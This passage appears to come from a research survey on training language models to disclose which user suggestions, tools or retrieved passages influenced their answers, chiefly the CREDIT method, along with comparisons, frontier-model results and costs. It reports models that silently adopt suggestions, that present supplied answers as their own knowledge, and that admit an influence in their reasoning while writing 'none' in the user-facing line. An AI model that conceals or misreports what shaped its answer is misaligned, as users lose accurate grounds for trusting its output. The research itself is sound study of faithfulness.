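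On SNLI sentence pairs, the share of influential cues that the simulator could detect from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Hase and Potts measured overall success by the geometric mean of the share of influential cues detected and the share of harmless cues correctly ignored. In a direct comparison, their method raised this score by 27 points and VFT by 5. Accuracy on the questions usually changed by only 1 or 2 points.

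The method worked much less well beyond cues that favour an answer. When the changed question asked something related, such as which item is least common instead of most common, predictions improved by about 2 points. On some datasets, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues that argued against an answer raised the score only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues that favoured one. This matters in practice because people often tell a model which answer they think is wrong.

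### CREDIT: relabelling one line

People who use a model often see only its final answer, so Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to say in that answer what influenced it. Their method, CREDIT, covers the influence of answers supplied with the question by a user, a retrieved passage, a tool or another AI.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, and a last line that begins "RELIED ON". The program then asks the same question four times without the suggestion. If the model first answered Sydney and at most one of the four new answers is Sydney, the suggestion was influential, so the program changes the last line to name the suggestion and say that the model would not have given this answer without it. If at least three of the four are Sydney, or the model first rejected Sydney,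 the last line becomes "none". The program discards cases with exactly two matches.

The program doesn't change the reasoning or the answer, so the model trains on its own text with one corrected line. Qwen3-8B's training set had 27,498 of these examples. The table shows how the trained model handled users' suggestions on new questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of other suggestions that it doesn't credit, so guessing gives 0.50.

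| Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not credited | Other suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Told to credit only what changed its answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| VFT, final line | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| VFT, reasoning | 0.74 | 20% | 32% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The shuffled version had the same training, except that each example got its last line from another example chosen at random. It learned to write such lines but not when to write them, so CREDIT's gain must come from correct labels. The VFT rows come from a simplified version of VFT in which the program added a fixed sentence to the reasoning. That model often acknowledged a suggestion in its reasoning and then wrote "none" in the line the user would see.

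CREDIT also raised balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B, and from about 0.6 to between 0.85 and 0.87 for two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. But a user could do nearly as well by assuming that the suggestion mattered whenever the answer agrees with it. This simple rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for the two DeepSeek models it beat CREDIT on the largest set of questions. The rule works because a model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. In a stricter test that uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule can do no better than chance, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

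### What CREDIT still gets wrong

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 responses across users' suggestions and five other kinds of information. The researchers examined 50 false credits and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false credits, the model would have given the same answer without the information. One user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model credited the user even though it answered 32 all four times without the suggestion. In 32 of the omissions, the model presented an answer it had been given as its own knowledge. For example, it accepted a user's suggestion that the actor Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, although it answered "Bobby Ewing" every time without the suggestion.

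The researchers found only 8 of the 100 influence labels questionable. In one, the program had treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers.

CREDIT transferred to some new kinds of information but not all. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata, but barely changed from 0.62 for notes in the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. Training on users' suggestions alone taught the model to credit either users or nobody, which lowered its balanced accuracy for crediting tools from 0.72 to 0.53.

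The last line can also contradict the reasoning, because models often draft the line while they reason and CREDIT corrects only the final version. Among responses that contained a draft, the draft and the final line disagreed in 2 per cent before training and 26 per cent after.

On answers that adopted the suggestion, a simple classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's last line raised the AUC to 0.87, so the line contains some further information. But much of the influence is predictable from the question and suggested answer alone, for instance because some questions are harder than others. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model observes its own computation.

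### Why the same reward failed

Zhou and colleagues also tried Cheah and colleagues' reward on Qwen3-8B, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. They draw no conclusion about the original method because their version omitted three parts of it.

They did not balance the examples. About 79 per cent of the model's answers were not influenced by the suggestion, so a model that always wrote "none" would earn 79 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 50 per cent in the original. They also trained the whole response, not just the explanation, which allowed the model to earn the reward by ignoring the suggestion and writing "none". Accuracy did rise during training, from 0.63 to 0.79. They measured influence separately for each response, using one answer without the suggestion, while Cheah and colleagues measured it once with the initial model.

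The low starting rate of credits probably made this training harder. Qwen3-8B credited only 2 to 5 per cent of influential suggestions during the training. At 3 per cent, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct credit only about a fifth of the time, and without one the reward can't reinforce correct credits. CREDIT avoids this problem because the program writes the correct line itself.

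### How often 2026 models disclose an influence

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave the same instruction to eleven frontier models without training them further. The models' balanced accuracy on users' suggestions ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table includes six of these models, with up to 3,416 responses from each.

| Model | Influenced answers | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
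|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 897 | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, CREDIT | 904 | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the frontier models rarely disclosed that a suggestion had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini credited the user whether or not the suggestion had mattered. But suggestions swayed the frontier models much less often than the trained Qwen3-8B, so all eleven left fewer influenced answers undisclosed. Claude Opus 5.5 left about 113, compared with about 289 for Qwen3-8B. A user who wants to avoid unacknowledged influence might therefore still be better off with a frontier model, although its answer of "none" would be little evidence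 that a suggestion hadn't changed a particular answer.

All the methods above learn from a comparison between two runs of a model. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to add a confession after the answer. According to Zhou and colleagues, that work neither used interventions to measure influence nor tested for false credit.

### The cost of asking again

CREDIT needs four extra answers for each training question, and the same four are reused for every kind of information. There are at most about 7,500 questions, so it needs at most about 30,000 answers. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations to write one and about 5 × 10¹⁷ to write all 30,000. A graphics processor performing 10 trillion useful operations per second would take about 14 hours. Another model also has to judge whether the answers match, which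 takes more computation.

All the experiments in the CREDIT study, including discarded runs, took about 650 hours of processor time, or $1,300 at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding charges for outside models. In *ER-Test*, people took 110 seconds to highlight each example. At that speed, 27,498 labels would take 840 hours and cost $8,400 at $10 an hour. Hase and Potts offer a small version of their experiment that costs about $6.25 and takes 2.5 hours, including training and testing. Having people highlight its 800 training questions would cost about $244 at the same speed and wage.

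Human labels can be reused for many models, however, while labels measured from a model have to be made again for each one. The $1,300 for the four models that Zhou and colleagues trained works out to $325 per model, so the $8,400 of human labels would become cheaper after about 26 models. The human labels would still not measure the same thing, because people can't tell from a question which suggestions will change a model's answer.

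Training time also depends on the method. Hase and Potts reached a score of 78 in two hours by rewriting faulty reasoning, but needed more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone. Cheah and colleagues trained each model for about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Collecting labels may take more trials as models improve, because influential examples become rarer. Suggestions influenced about 26 per cent of untrained Qwen3-8B's answers and under 4 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's, so collecting the same number of influential examples from Opus would take about seven times as many questions. Inserting random words has even less effect. Siegel and colleagues found that it changed one large model's answer 1.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, a program would have to try about 214,000 insertions to find 3,000 that changed the answer.

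Someone who needs to know whether a suggestion mattered can also skip the training and ask the model again without the suggestion. One extra answer matches the four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is slightly optimistic because that answer is one of the four. After 30,000 questions, running this check on every answer would take as many extra answers as CREDIT used to make its labels. With two sources of information, the full four-answer test takes eight extra answers per question, and some information, such as the history of a conversation, can't be removed without changing the task. CREDIT's statement is less accurate, but it comes in the original response. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend also using outside checks, such as re-running the model, because a user might mistake "none" for proof.
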